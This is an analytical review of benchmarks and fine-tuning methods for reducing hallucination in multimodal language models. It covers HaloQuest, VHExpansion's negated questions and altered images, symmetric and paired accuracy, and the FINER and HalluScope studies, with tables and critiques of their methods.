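Auto-Eval's overall scores for the trained MiniGPT4 models are inconsistent with its scores by image type. The larger model scores 32.0% on synthetic images and 33.2% on real ones, which cannot average to its overall score of 40.1%. The human ratings are consistent, so the figures below come from them.

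### Results of training on HaloQuest

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model first on VQA v2, a large set of ordinary, short-answer questions about images, and then on a mixture of VQA v2 and HaloQuest. The table shows accuracy on HaloQuest's test split at each stage.

| Model | Original model | After VQA v2 | After VQA v2 and HaloQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, 8B | 10.9% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
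| mPLUG-Owl, 7B | 9.7% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| MiniGPT4, 7B | 18.6% | 10.5% | 26.6% |
| MiniGPT4, 13B | 18.7% | 18.3% | 35.5% |

Wang and colleagues compare the last two columns, which show a gain of at least 16 percentage points for every model. For the smaller MiniGPT4, half of that gain only reverses the drop from 18.6% to 10.5% when it trained on VQA v2, perhaps because short answers leave little room to object to a question. Its gain over the original model is 8 points, and the same unpaired calculation gives an interval from about 3 to 13 points. Even this smaller gain is clearer than the one on VHTest, because the test has 608 items. BLIP2's gain over the original model is 23 points, give or take 4 or 5.

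These models were weak before training and remained weak afterwards. BEiT-3, a much smaller model that was not trained on HaloQuest, scored 35.9%, about the same as the best trained model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading commercial model of the time, scored 76.1% on the images without people. The experiment shows that training can correct many failures in models that fail almost everywhere, but not how much a strong model would gain. Later researchers have applied the idea to better models. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the paper's own false-premise dataset, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

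The scores for each kind of question give a better idea of what the models learned.

| Model | False premise | Insufficient context | Visually challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, 8B | 5.0% → 33.0% | 1.7% → 29.8% | 26.8% → 38.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl, 7B | 1.0% → 21.1% | 2.5% → 20.7% | 29.0% → 37.2% |
| MiniGPT4, 7B | 13.2% → 23.8% | 15.7% → 25.6% | 26.5% → 32.2% |
| MiniGPT4, 13B | 16.2% → 33.0% | 36.4% → 48.8% | 10.4% → 31.2% |

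After training, BLIP2 answered about 140 more questions correctly than the original model did. About 85 of these had false premises, 34 lacked context, and only 21 asked for a visible detail. So about 85% of the gain came from questions where the right response is to deny the premise or say that the image does not show the answer. The share is about the same for mPLUG-Owl.

Models that invent answers to questions with false premises need to learn to reject the premise, but they can learn this partly from the wording of the questions, without looking more closely at the image. The visually challenging questions are a better test of whether a model looks more closely, because denying their premise would be wrong. All four models improved on these questions, but there are only 183 of them, so the gains of mPLUG-Owl and the smaller MiniGPT4 could be due to chance. The larger MiniGPT4 gained most,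 but its original score was far below that of the smaller version, so it may have started with a problem other than poor vision.

Wang and colleagues kept every vision encoder frozen, which also limited how much training could improve the models' vision. In BLIP2 and MiniGPT4 they trained only parts of the connector, and in mPLUG-Owl they trained the language model with LoRA. A connector can learn to pass on more of what the encoder captures, but it can't recover details that the encoder loses. Huang and colleagues did train the encoder, but their results are too uncertain to show whether this helped on held-out items.

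Training on HaloQuest raised BLIP2's score from 11.5% to 36.6% on synthetic images and from 9.7% to 29.0% on real ones, and the other three models also improved on both. Across the models tested without HaloQuest training, scores on the two kinds of image had a correlation of 0.97. These results are some evidence that findings from VHTest, whose images are all synthetic, also apply to real images. The evidence is limited because VHTest's images come from prompts designed to cause errors, while HaloQuest's synthetic images come from public galleries.

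### HaloQuest training and other tests

Wang and colleagues report that training on HaloQuest did not harm performance on VQA v2, where scores rose by 0 to 0.7 percentage points. But VQA v2 was part of the training mixture, and the models trained with HaloQuest had an additional round of training on it. The result shows that a model can keep an ability it continues to train on, but it is weak evidence about abilities that were not in the mixture. Wang and colleagues also used different prompts, asking BLIP2 for a "short answer" on VQA v2 and an "answer" on HaloQuest, so a model could learn to challenge questions under the HaloQuest prompt and still answer as usual under the VQA v2 prompt.

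POPE is a more independent test. Wang and colleagues tested two of the models on a version that uses images from Visual Genome, which is not a source of HaloQuest's images.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl, accuracy | 50% → 64% | 54% → 62% | 51% → 57% |
| mPLUG-Owl, F1 | 63% → 71% | 61% → 67% | 60% → 65% |
| MiniGPT4, accuracy | 72% → 80% | 68% → 75% | 63% → 69% |
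| MiniGPT4, F1 | 73% → 79% | 69% → 74% | 65% → 70% |

Both accuracy and F1 improved on every version. This is the best evidence in either experiment that training on a benchmark's own questions can reduce errors on questions from elsewhere. However, mPLUG-Owl was at or near the level of guessing before training, and its F1 on the adversarial version afterwards was still below the 67% that a model gets by answering "yes" every time. LLaVA-1.5 started with an F1 of 85.9 on POPE and lost a point after Huang and colleagues trained it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why only one raised the POPE score, but a model that starts near chance has much more to gain from learning that "no" is sometimes the right answer.

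## Enlarging a benchmark with negated questions and altered images

Building VHTest took hundreds of hours of human work. *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Zhongye Liu and colleagues at Duke University, two of whom had also built VHTest, presents VHExpansion, a method that automatically creates new items from existing ones. It negates the question, alters the image, or does both. The team applied it to POPE, VHTest and MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP has trouble telling apart. LLaVA-1.5 scored far higher on POPE after training on the enlarged data. But half the questions in both that test and the enlarged training data are negated, so the model may have learned to judge images better or only to read negated questions.

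### How VHExpansion makes new items

VHExpansion works on yes/no questions. Zhongye Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to negate them in one of two ways. It can turn the question into a statement and put "Is it false that" in front, or, in simple cases, change "a" or "an" to "no". "Is there a chair in the image?" becomes "Is it false that there is a chair in the image?" or "Is there no chair in the image?", and the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". Four annotators checked 100 pairs of questions from each benchmark and accepted every negation.

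The images change in two ways. Ordinary alterations imitate everyday editing by adding random noise, brightness, blur or JPEG compression, and should leave the correct answer the same. Some of these changes are substantial. For example, the brightness setting adds half of the full range to every pixel, which pushes everything already brighter than the midpoint to the maximum. But the alterations usually made little difference to the scores. The largest drop on POPE was for LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA-1.5, whose score fell from 0.843 to 0.646 when the images were blurry.

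A computed alteration lowers scores much more, but it requires access to the weights of the model under test. If the model answers the original item correctly, an optimisation procedure searches for a change to the image that moves the connector's output far from its original value. If the model already answers wrongly, the procedure keeps the output similar so that the error persists. No colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. On POPE, these changes lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 0.468 to 0.017. Because each change depends on the model's original answer, the images are a worst case by design, and the score does not estimate how often the model errs on ordinary photographs.

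For training data, GPT-4o also rephrases each question four times, giving five wordings including the original. Each original item has four combinations, since the question can be plain or negated and the image can be original or altered. With five wordings of each combination, one item becomes 20 training items.

### Symmetric accuracy

The scores above are symmetric accuracies, meaning the share of items for which a model answers both the question and its negation correctly. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero. Zhongye Liu and colleagues introduce this metric because some models, including LLaVA-1.5, tend to answer "yes" whatever the image shows.

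Suppose a model ignores the image and says "yes" with probability $p$, and a share $q$ of the test's correct answers are "yes". It gets a "yes" item right with probability $p$ and a "no" item right with probability $1-p$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

Unless $p$ is exactly one half, this depends on $q$, which is a property of the test. For symmetric accuracy, the model must say "yes" and then "no" on a "yes" item, and "no" and then "yes" on a "no" item. If its guesses are independent, both sequences have the same probability:

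$$\text{symmetric accuracy} = q\,p(1-p) + (1-q)(1-p)\,p = p(1-p)$$

Symmetric accuracy therefore does not depend on the share $q$. A model that guesses "yes" 90% of the time has an accuracy of 0.74 on a test where 80% of the correct answers are "yes", 0.50 on a balanced test and 0.26 on a test where only 20% are "yes". Its symmetric accuracy is 0.09 on all three. Independent guessing yields at most 0.25, which a fair coin achieves, so a symmetric accuracy of 0.4 is better than it looks to a reader used to ordinary accuracy.

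The proof assumes that the model is equally likely to say "yes" to a plain question and to a negated one. A model could instead have a different habit for each. If it says "yes" to plain questions with probability $p_1$ and to negated questions with probability $p_2$, its symmetric accuracy is

$$q\,p_1(1-p_2) + (1-q)(1-p_1)\,p_2$$

and $q$ is back. With $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, the result is $q$ itself. On a balanced test, then, a model can score 0.5 without looking at any image, by answering "yes" to every plain question and "no" to every negated one. This matters for fine-tuning, because training on negated questions could teach a model that kind of habit.

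### The gap on POPE

LLaVA-1.5 has an accuracy of 0.861 on POPE but a symmetric accuracy of only 0.468. Cambrian-1, a model with four vision encoders, ranks above LLaVA-NeXT on accuracy (0.887 against 0.879) but below it on symmetric accuracy (0.745 against 0.798).

The gap must come from the answers to the negated questions. Symmetric accuracy was meant to correct for an uneven mix of correct answers, but such a mix cannot explain the gap because POPE is balanced. On a balanced test, a guessing model has an accuracy of 0.5 whichever answer it favors.

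Zhongye Liu and colleagues report that negating POPE's 9,000 questions produced 3,978 new errors by LLaVA-1.5. If this is the number of negated questions the model got wrong, it answered the other 55.8% correctly, and subtraction gives the rest of the table. This reading is an inference, but it is arithmetically consistent with both published scores for all seven models on POPE.

| Plain question | Negated question | Share of pairs |
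|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 46.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 39.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 9.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% |

A model that understands negation but mistakes a shadow for a chair would get both questions wrong, answering "yes" to "Is there a chair?" and "no" to "Is there no chair?" LLaVA-1.5 got both wrong in only about 5% of pairs. In 48%, it gave the same answer to both questions, and in most of those pairs its answer to the plain question was correct. So the low symmetric accuracy on POPE mainly reflects trouble with the negated wording.

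GPT-4o's results also raise a doubt about the marking. It had the same accuracy as LLaVA-1.5, 0.861, but its symmetric accuracy was 0.425, with 4,504 new errors, almost exactly half of the negated questions. A model that gave the same answer to every negated question would produce this pattern. In English, "no" is a natural reply to "Is there no chair?" both when there is a chair ("No, there is one") and when there isn't ("No, there isn't"). *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) lists searching the reply for "yes" or "no" among the ways to mark POPE. A program that did this would count "No, there isn't" as an error even when it describes the image correctly. The published totals aren't enough to tell whether this happened. But GPT-4o had the highest symmetric accuracy of the seven models on MMVP, at 0.663, so it can handle at least some kinds of negation. The annotators checked whether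 the negations were correct, but this doesn't establish how a person would naturally answer them.

### Training on the enlarged items

Zhongye Liu and colleagues took 200 random items from each benchmark and fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 either on those items alone or on those items plus the ones VHExpansion made from them through negation, computed image changes and rephrasing. In both cases, they added 4,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's own fine-tuning data and trained for one epoch with LoRA. They tested on the remaining items and on versions of them with computed image changes.

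| Test | Before training | Original items | Enlarged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, symmetric accuracy | 0.180 | 0.189 | 0.711 |
| VHTest, symmetric accuracy | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.225 |
| MMVP, symmetric accuracy | 0.207 | 0.172 | 0.343 |

The starting score on POPE is lower here (0.180) than in the earlier comparison (0.468) because this test includes the altered images. If each test had equal numbers of original and altered images, the untrained model would score about 0.20 on MMVP and 0.21 on VHTest, very close to the published values. On POPE it would score 0.24 rather than 0.180, so altered images may make up more than half of that test, or the test may differ in some other way that the paper does not describe.

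The jump on POPE is far too large to be chance. The other changes are less certain. Only 100 MMVP items remained after 200 went into training, so the test had about 200 pairs, including the altered versions. The MMVP scores correspond to roughly 41 correct pairs before training, 34 after training on the original items and 68 after training on the enlarged set. A loss of seven pairs is weak evidence that training on the original items did harm. On VHTest, the gain from the enlarged set is about two percentage points, which could also be chance. The final score of 0.225 is still well below the 0.5 that the blind rule described above would score.

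After training on the original items, LLaVA-1.5's MME scores fell from 1459.3 to 1456.7 for perception and from 335.4 to 327.5 for cognition. Training on the enlarged set lowered them to 1434.4 and 323.9, or 1.7% and 3.4% below the starting scores. Zhongye Liu and colleagues describe this as maintaining general performance, which is reasonable for drops of this size. But MME also contains yes/no questions about existence, count, position and colour, and *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses those four parts as a hallucination test. If training had made the model better at judging what is in an image, scores on those parts should have risen, but only the totals are available, and they fell. The totals also seem to come from a single model, although the item counts suggest that Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each benchmark.

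### Better vision or better reading

Zhongye Liu and colleagues conclude that training on their enlarged data reduces hallucination more than training on the original items. But the two training sets differ in several ways, some of which have little to do with hallucination.

One is the number of hallucination items. The enlarged set had 4,000 according to the paper's description of the experiment, or 2,000 (200 originals and 1,800 additions) according to its introduction. Both figures are at least ten times the 200 in the comparison. Hallucination items made up about 5% of the smaller training mixture and between a third and a half of the larger one. With a single epoch at a learning rate of 0.0000018, 200 items may have been too few to change the model much. POPE has 9,000 questions, so Zhongye Liu and colleagues could have trained a model on 4,000 of the originals and still had thousands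 left for testing.

The wording matters more. Half of the enlarged items were negated questions, and the 200 original items included none of GPT-4o's negations. Every pair in the test contains one. LLaVA-1.5 also handled negation poorly. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 multimodal models on 7,379 negated questions with two possible answers, such as "Who did not write this book?". LLaVA-1.5-7B got 73.3% of the plain versions right and 47.9% of the negated ones, and the 13-billion-parameter version got 74.3% and 40.3%. Scores below 50% suggest that the models often ignore the "not" and answer the plain question. Zhang and colleagues found the word "not" in only 1.1% of the conversations in LLaVA's fine-tuning data and suggest that more examples of negation would help.

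Newer models still have this weakness. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models open questions, then the same questions with a negation added. On two sets of questions about images, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original, correct answer to the negated question in 39% and 43% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 26% and 31%. Both models also repeated answers to questions without images, where poor vision cannot be the cause. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models given only text, with Qwen3 scoring 88.7% on positive prompts and 64.0% on negated ones.

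Yoon, Lim and colleagues also found that open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. If the same holds for yes/no questions, a model could do worse on negated questions as its vision improves, and its symmetric accuracy could fall.

Prompting gives another reason to suspect that the errors come from the language side. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) describes a prompting method that improves answers to negated questions about images without any training. Prompting doesn't change the vision encoder, so any improvement must come from how the model handles the question and the visual information it already has.

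A rough calculation shows what LLaVA-1.5 could score on POPE if training taught it to handle negation perfectly and changed nothing else. On unaltered images, it would answer both a question and its negation correctly whenever it got the plain question right, for a symmetric accuracy of 0.861. On altered images, suppose it got no useful information from them but had learned to give opposite answers to a question and its negation. It would then score 0.5. An even mix of unaltered and altered images gives 0.68, and a mix with enough altered images to explain the starting score of 0.180 gives about 0.63. The published result is 0.711. The model would need only some correct information from the altered images to make up the difference, and it may have had that before training.

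The same calculation gives 0.57 for MMVP and 0.52 for VHTest, but the trained model reached only 0.343 and 0.225, so it probably did not learn to handle negation in general. POPE's questions all have the same form, so their negations are nearly identical too. Training may have taught the model to read those negations without helping much with the more varied questions in VHTest and MMVP. The results are also consistent with some visual improvement, since it is probably easier to learn to tell whether a common object is present than which way it faces or how many there are.

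The enlarged training set and the test both contain images with computed changes, so the model may have learned to cope with that kind of distortion. This would make it more robust, but it would be only weak evidence that the model hallucinates less on ordinary photographs. Zhongye Liu and colleagues do not report training runs with only negation, only altered images or only rephrasing, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

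### A control with ordinary questions

These results suggest that the POPE gain comes largely from learning the negated wording, and an experiment could test this directly. A researcher would take ordinary yes/no questions about images, unrelated to any hallucination benchmark, and negate them with the same prompt. The number of questions, the image alterations and the rephrasing would match VHExpansion's training set. The researcher would then train LLaVA-1.5 on this data and run the same POPE test.

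*VQA-LOL* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) tested LXMERT, an earlier model for answering questions about images, on negated and combined questions. It built these from yes/no questions in VQA v2 on which all annotators had agreed. For example, "Is there beer?" and "Is the man wearing shoes?" became "Is there no beer?", "Is the man not wearing shoes?" and combinations with "and" and "or". The original LXMERT answered 50.8% of the new questions correctly, about the same as guessing. When a program split each question into its parts and combined LXMERT's separate answers by the rules of logic, accuracy rose to 86.4% with no further training. LXMERT could already extract the necessary information from the images but failed when the questions had a more complex form.

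Training on the new questions had almost the same effect as splitting them. LXMERT's accuracy on them rose to 85.0%, while its accuracy on plain yes/no questions went from 86.7% to 85.3%. The model learned the logic of the questions but got no better at answering simple ones. The VHExpansion results would show the same pattern if the gain were purely linguistic, but the comparison has limits. Gokhale and colleagues tried up to 100,000 composed questions and found that LXMERT needed a large number of them, while LLaVA-1.5 had at most about 2,000 negated ones. LLaVA-1.5 may need fewer examples, though, because its language model is much larger and was trained on far more text.

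If training on ordinary negated questions also raised LLaVA-1.5's symmetric accuracy on POPE to around 0.7, the hallucination items would have contributed little beyond their wording. If accuracy stayed near 0.2, the gain would have come from the items themselves. Without any new training, Zhongye Liu and colleagues could also publish the fine-tuned model's accuracy on plain POPE questions with unaltered images. The model got 86.1% of those right before fine-tuning, and a clear rise would be evidence that training improved more than the reading of negated questions.

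## New training data built by a benchmark's recipe or from a model's errors

VHExpansion reuses a benchmark's questions. Other researchers keep their benchmark for testing and build separate training data, either by writing new questions with the same recipe or by looking for images that a particular model gets wrong. Four such projects, FINER, HalluScope, DASH and ODE, report large gains on the failures they target. It is less clear how far these gains extend to other kinds of questions.

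### How FINER builds its questions

Models do worse when a question mixes one false detail with several true ones. Xiao and colleagues asked the open model InternVL-3.5-14B yes/no questions of increasing length. Each question contained one false detail, so the right answer was always "no". On COCO images, accuracy fell from about 80% for questions that named a single object to about 20% for the longest ones. POPE can't detect this weakness because its questions each cover only one object.

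FINER consists of two tests with about 88,000 multiple-choice questions in total. FINER-CompreCap uses 560 COCO images for which people have listed the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. FINER-DOCCI uses 5,000 images from outside COCO with long captions written by people. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the objects, attributes and relations from those captions.

A language model then proposed four replacements for each object, attribute and relation. The replacements were meant to be false, but some were true. For one image, the model replaced "wall" with "ground", although the ground was clearly visible. To catch such cases, Xiao and colleagues had a large multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, pick the true item from the five. When Qwen confidently picked a replacement instead, the language model wrote a new one. This filter also removed some valid replacements that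 Qwen had mistaken for the true item, which may make the tests slightly easier for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model from the same family.

Most questions name up to six objects, up to five attributes of one object, or up to three relations. For the picture with the cat and the door frame, the negative question is "Can you see cat and pillar in this image?" One option says yes. The other four begin "No, but I can see" and continue with different pairs of objects, and only one of these four is correct. The positive version names the cat and the door frame, so the "yes" option is correct.

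The remaining questions begin with "what" and contain a false premise, such as "What is the dog with yellow fur standing under?" when the dog is brown. The right option corrects the colour. Another option names the table the dog is standing under, but it counts as wrong because choosing it accepts the false colour.

People find these questions fairly easy. Volunteers who answered 20 questions of each kind from each test had a paired accuracy between 90% and 97.5%.

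### Paired accuracy

Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model answers both the positive and the negative question correctly. If $c_i^+$ is 1 when the model gets the positive question of pair $i$ right and 0 otherwise, and $c_i^-$ is the same for the negative question, then for $N$ pairs

$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^+\, c_i^-$$

A model that picks at random among five options has a one-in-five chance on each question, so it gets both right in $\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{5} = 4\%$ of pairs. Xiao and colleagues also consider a guesser that first chooses at random between "yes" and "no", then picks one of the four "no" options if it chose "no". It is right half the time on positive questions and an eighth of the time on negative ones, so it gets both right in 6.25% of pairs. A model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" scores zero.

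Both calculations assume that the two guesses are independent. But except for the "what" questions, both versions of a question offer the same five descriptions, one true and four false. A model that ignored the image and chose the same description both times would get both questions right whenever that description was true, which is 20% of the time if it chose at random. If it could also tell from the wording which description was most plausible, it would do better. Running the tests without the images would show how much of a score such guessing can explain.

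### From a caption to a preference pair

The training data for FINER-Tuning come from Pixmo, a collection of images with long captions. Suppose that a caption mentions a car with a yellow bumper. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, extracts the phrase "a car with a yellow bumper". It then changes one detail to make a false phrase, "a car with a chrome bumper". A program inserts both phrases into a template, which produces two training examples for DPO:

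| | Negative question | Positive question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this image contain a car with a chrome bumper? | Does this image contain a car with a yellow bumper? |
| Accepted answer | No, but this image contains a car with a yellow bumper. | Yes, this image contains a car with a yellow bumper. |
| Rejected answer | Yes, this image contains a car with a chrome bumper. | No, but this image contains a car with a chrome bumper. |

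(One formula in the supplement swaps the phrases for negative questions, which would make the accepted answer false. This is probably a mistake, since the main text describes the pairs as above.) For "what" questions, Phi-4 writes both the questions and the answers.

Xiao and colleagues took three precautions against leakage. They used no images from COCO or from DOCCI's training split. They generated the data with Phi-4 because the false details in the tests came from Qwen3 and Gemini. They also used five question templates so that the model would not adapt to a single wording.

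The last precaution is weaker than it sounds because one of the five templates is the test's own. Its question is "Can you see ... in this image?", and its answers begin "Yes, I can see" and "No, but I can see", as the test options do. About a fifth of the training examples on objects, attributes and relations therefore use the test's wording. All the templates also share the test's design, in which one detail is false and the right response denies it and gives the true one. The precautions make it unlikely that the model learned the test images or the habits of one particular language model, but it could still have learned the test's wording and design.

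The amount of training data ranged from 40,000 examples for LLaVA-1.6 to 160,000 for the InternVL models. With longer training, the loss on held-out examples fell close to zero, but test results improved little and sometimes got worse. So a model can learn to rank the training pairs almost perfectly and still fail many test questions. If Xiao and colleagues chose these amounts of data based on the test results, the published scores are slightly too favourable.

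### Results on FINER's own tests

The table shows paired accuracy before and after FINER-Tuning, with two untrained models for comparison.

| Model | Test | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | CompreCap | 25.3 → 48.4 | 13.0 → 38.4 | 7.6 → 24.2 | 15.3 → 22.1 |
| | DOCCI | 10.1 → 26.4 | 12.3 → 29.4 | 8.2 → 24.7 | 13.3 → 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CompreCap | 69.2 → 71.4 | 62.5 → 67.0 | 30.1 → 38.3 | 28.9 → 34.8 |
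| | DOCCI | 48.7 → 49.8 | 47.5 → 52.2 | 36.7 → 43.4 | 23.4 → 28.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | CompreCap | 75.0 → 77.1 | 72.5 → 78.9 | 49.8 → 64.1 | 23.5 → 34.2 |
| | DOCCI | 58.1 → 62.6 | 54.3 → 60.1 | 41.8 → 52.7 | 16.8 → 23.7 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | CompreCap | 74.5 → 80.0 | 68.1 → 78.9 | 47.0 → 71.2 | 21.8 → 30.1 |
| | DOCCI | 58.6 → 65.9 | 55.9 → 65.0 | 41.4 → 57.0 | 15.6 → 23.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B, untrained | CompreCap | 77.8 | 78.1 | 66.8 | 50.9 |
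| | DOCCI | 62.3 | 64.8 | 54.2 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | CompreCap | 75.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 58.2 |
| | DOCCI | 64.4 | 64.5 | 56.7 | 49.6 |

All 32 scores rose. Among the newer models, the largest gain was InternVL-3.5-14B's rise on relations from 47.0% to 71.2%, or about 520 more correct pairs out of 2,140, which is too large to be due to chance. After training, this model did better on objects, attributes and relations than the 38-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. It remained far behind on "what" questions, scoring 30.1% against 50.9% on FINER-CompreCap.

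The gains were larger for longer questions. On FINER-CompreCap, InternVL-3.5-14B gained 8.3 points on questions with six objects, 19.1 on those with three attributes and 28.1 on those with three relations. The training therefore helps with the problem that motivated FINER, which is finding one error among many details.

One follow-up experiment suggests that the trained models still do not check every detail equally well. Xiao and colleagues took questions with three items and moved the false one to each position in turn. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 15 points lower when the last object was false than when the first was. Training improved the scores at every position, but differences between positions remained. The order would hardly matter if a model compared each item with the image separately.

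### Training on one kind of question

To test whether the models had learned something general, Xiao and colleagues trained separate versions of InternVL-3.5-8B, each on only one kind of question. Every version used 160,000 examples. The scores are paired accuracies on FINER-CompreCap.

| Training data | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 |
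| Objects only | 78.8 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 28.7 |
| Attributes only | 71.3 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 26.5 |
| Relations only | 69.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 24.1 |
| "What" questions only | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| All four | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 |

Xiao and colleagues point out that the models also improved on kinds of question they had not trained on, and conclude that FINER-Tuning teaches "a more general rejection pattern". The results for objects and "what" questions support this, since training on either raised all four scores. But training on relations raised the relation score by 16.9 points, lowered the object score by 5.0, and hardly changed the scores on attributes and "what" questions. Training on attributes alone also lowered the object score, by 2.9 points. With 3,150 pairs of object questions, chance alone would be unlikely to produce either drop.

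On average, a model gained 11.8 points on the kind of question it trained on and 1.9 points on the others. Some of the smaller changes may not be effects of training, because the untrained model's scores also differ between the paper's two tables. On "what" questions, for example, it scores 23.5% in one and 25.5% in the other. The evidence therefore supports some transfer between kinds of question, but most of the gain is on the kind used in training. Paired accuracy doesn't show whether the model trained on relations lost points by accepting false objects or by rejecting real ones.

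This experiment used DPO throughout. When Xiao and colleagues instead used SFT on both positive and negative questions, paired accuracy on objects fell by half.

### How HalluScope chooses plausible absent objects

The false premises in FINER's "what" questions concern an attribute of something that is really there. In HalluScope, the test that Khayatan and colleagues built to compare causes of hallucination, they concern objects that are missing altogether. To find absent objects that would fit the scene, POPE's adversarial version goes by how often objects appear together, which favours things that are common everywhere. Khayatan and colleagues instead use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which corrects for this:

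$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

$P(a)$ is the share of images that contain object $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both objects. Suppose tables and chairs each appear in 10% of images and 5% contain both. If the two were unrelated, 1% would contain both, so the ratio is 5 and the PMI is about 1.6. If people appear in half of all images, and 6% contain both a person and a table, the ratio is 1.2 and the PMI is 0.18. People appear with tables more often than chairs do, but chairs are more strongly associated with tables.

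For each candidate object, Khayatan and colleagues add up its positive PMI values with everything in the image. They then choose the highest-scoring candidate that is not in the image. For the baseball photograph, they chose the baseball cap. PMI gives very high values to rare objects that happen to appear together once, so some choices may be odd.

Two models check whether an object is absent. Grounding DINO, an object detector, decides the clear cases, and Qwen2-VL-7B decides the rest. Qwen2-VL-7B is also one of the five models tested, and it scored best on plausible absent objects. Its role in choosing the labels may have raised that score.

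GPT-5 mini then writes a question that assumes the absent object is present. LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.6% when asked directly about plausible absent objects, but 6.3% on false-premise questions about the same objects in the same images. In at least 48% of cases, then, it said the object was absent when asked directly but accepted a question that assumed it was present, which poor vision alone cannot explain. The other four models also scored 17 to 32 points lower on the false-premise questions.

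GPT-5 mini also grades the replies, and its instructions are lenient. It passes any reply that doesn't mention or clearly imply the absent object, and it passes doubtful cases too. For example, a model asked about the logo on a cap that isn't there could name a brand without mentioning the cap and still get credit for rejecting the premise.

### Training against false premises

Khayatan and colleagues propose a training method, HalluVL-DPO, to counter this failure. To create its synthetic images, GPT-5 mini turns ordinary captions into prompts for an image generator and lists objects that should be absent, and Grounding DINO checks the results. The questions include some with false premises, some with true premises, POPE-style questions about whether an object is present, and requests for a full description.

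The model being trained writes most of the answers, using hints in the prompt. If a question asks about high heels that are not in the picture, a hint that there are none produces a good answer, and a hint that they are there produces a hallucinated one. In the simplest version, only one of the two answers in a pair comes from a prompt with a hint. This keeps the training answers close to the model's own style, which helps DPO.

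Training only on description pairs from the simple version made Qwen2-VL-7B's captions more than 70% shorter. The accepted descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185, so DPO could succeed by teaching the model to write less. Khayatan and colleagues therefore added pairs of nearly equal length. For some, they used opposite hints for the two descriptions. For others, they replaced one sentence of a good description with a claim about an absent object and let the model continue from there.

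They also give more weight to some pairs than to others. For a prompt $x$ (the image and question together), an accepted answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[w \log \sigma\big(\beta(r_w - r_l)\big)\right], \qquad r_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

with $r_l$ defined in the same way for the rejected answer. If $w$ is 1 for every pair, this is the ordinary DPO loss with its terms rearranged. GPT-5 mini rates how much the two answers differ in meaning. Near-paraphrases get 1, answers that differ only in details get 2, and answers that disagree about whether an object is present get 3. The training program divides each rating by the average for that type of question. If half the pairs of one type have a rating of 2 and half a rating of 3, their weights are 0.8 and 1.2.

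Khayatan and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 pairs. The table shows the share of correct answers on HalluScope, averaged over its two halves.

| Model | Present objects | Unrelated absent objects | Plausible absent objects | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| with ordinary DPO | 87.4 | 94.0 | 76.5 | 83.5 |
| with weighted DPO | 84.3 | 95.2 | 81.3 | 84.7 |
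| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| with ordinary DPO | 93.4 | 96.1 | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| with weighted DPO | 92.0 | 96.4 | 84.8 | 82.8 |

The targeted failure largely disappeared, with LLaVA-1.5's score on false premises rising from 5.9% to 84.7%. The lenient marking is unlikely to explain most of this gain, because LLaVA-1.5 also improved greatly on a separate false-premise test in which doubtful answers are marked against the model. However, Khayatan and colleagues chose the training settings based on results on hallucination benchmarks, which makes the final scores somewhat too favourable.

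Qwen2-VL-7B gained 25 points on questions with false premises, but its score on plausible absent objects did not improve. It already detected that the object was missing in 85% of cases. Training seems to have taught it to use that information when a question assumes the object is present.

Such learning can depend closely on the form of the question. Khayatan and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 with their own version of Antidote, an earlier method for countering false premises. With the best settings they found, the model scored 81.8% on false premises, but its score on direct questions about plausible absent objects fell from 58.5% to 53.9%. In at least 28% of cases, therefore, it rejected a premise about an object but answered "yes" when asked directly whether that object was there.

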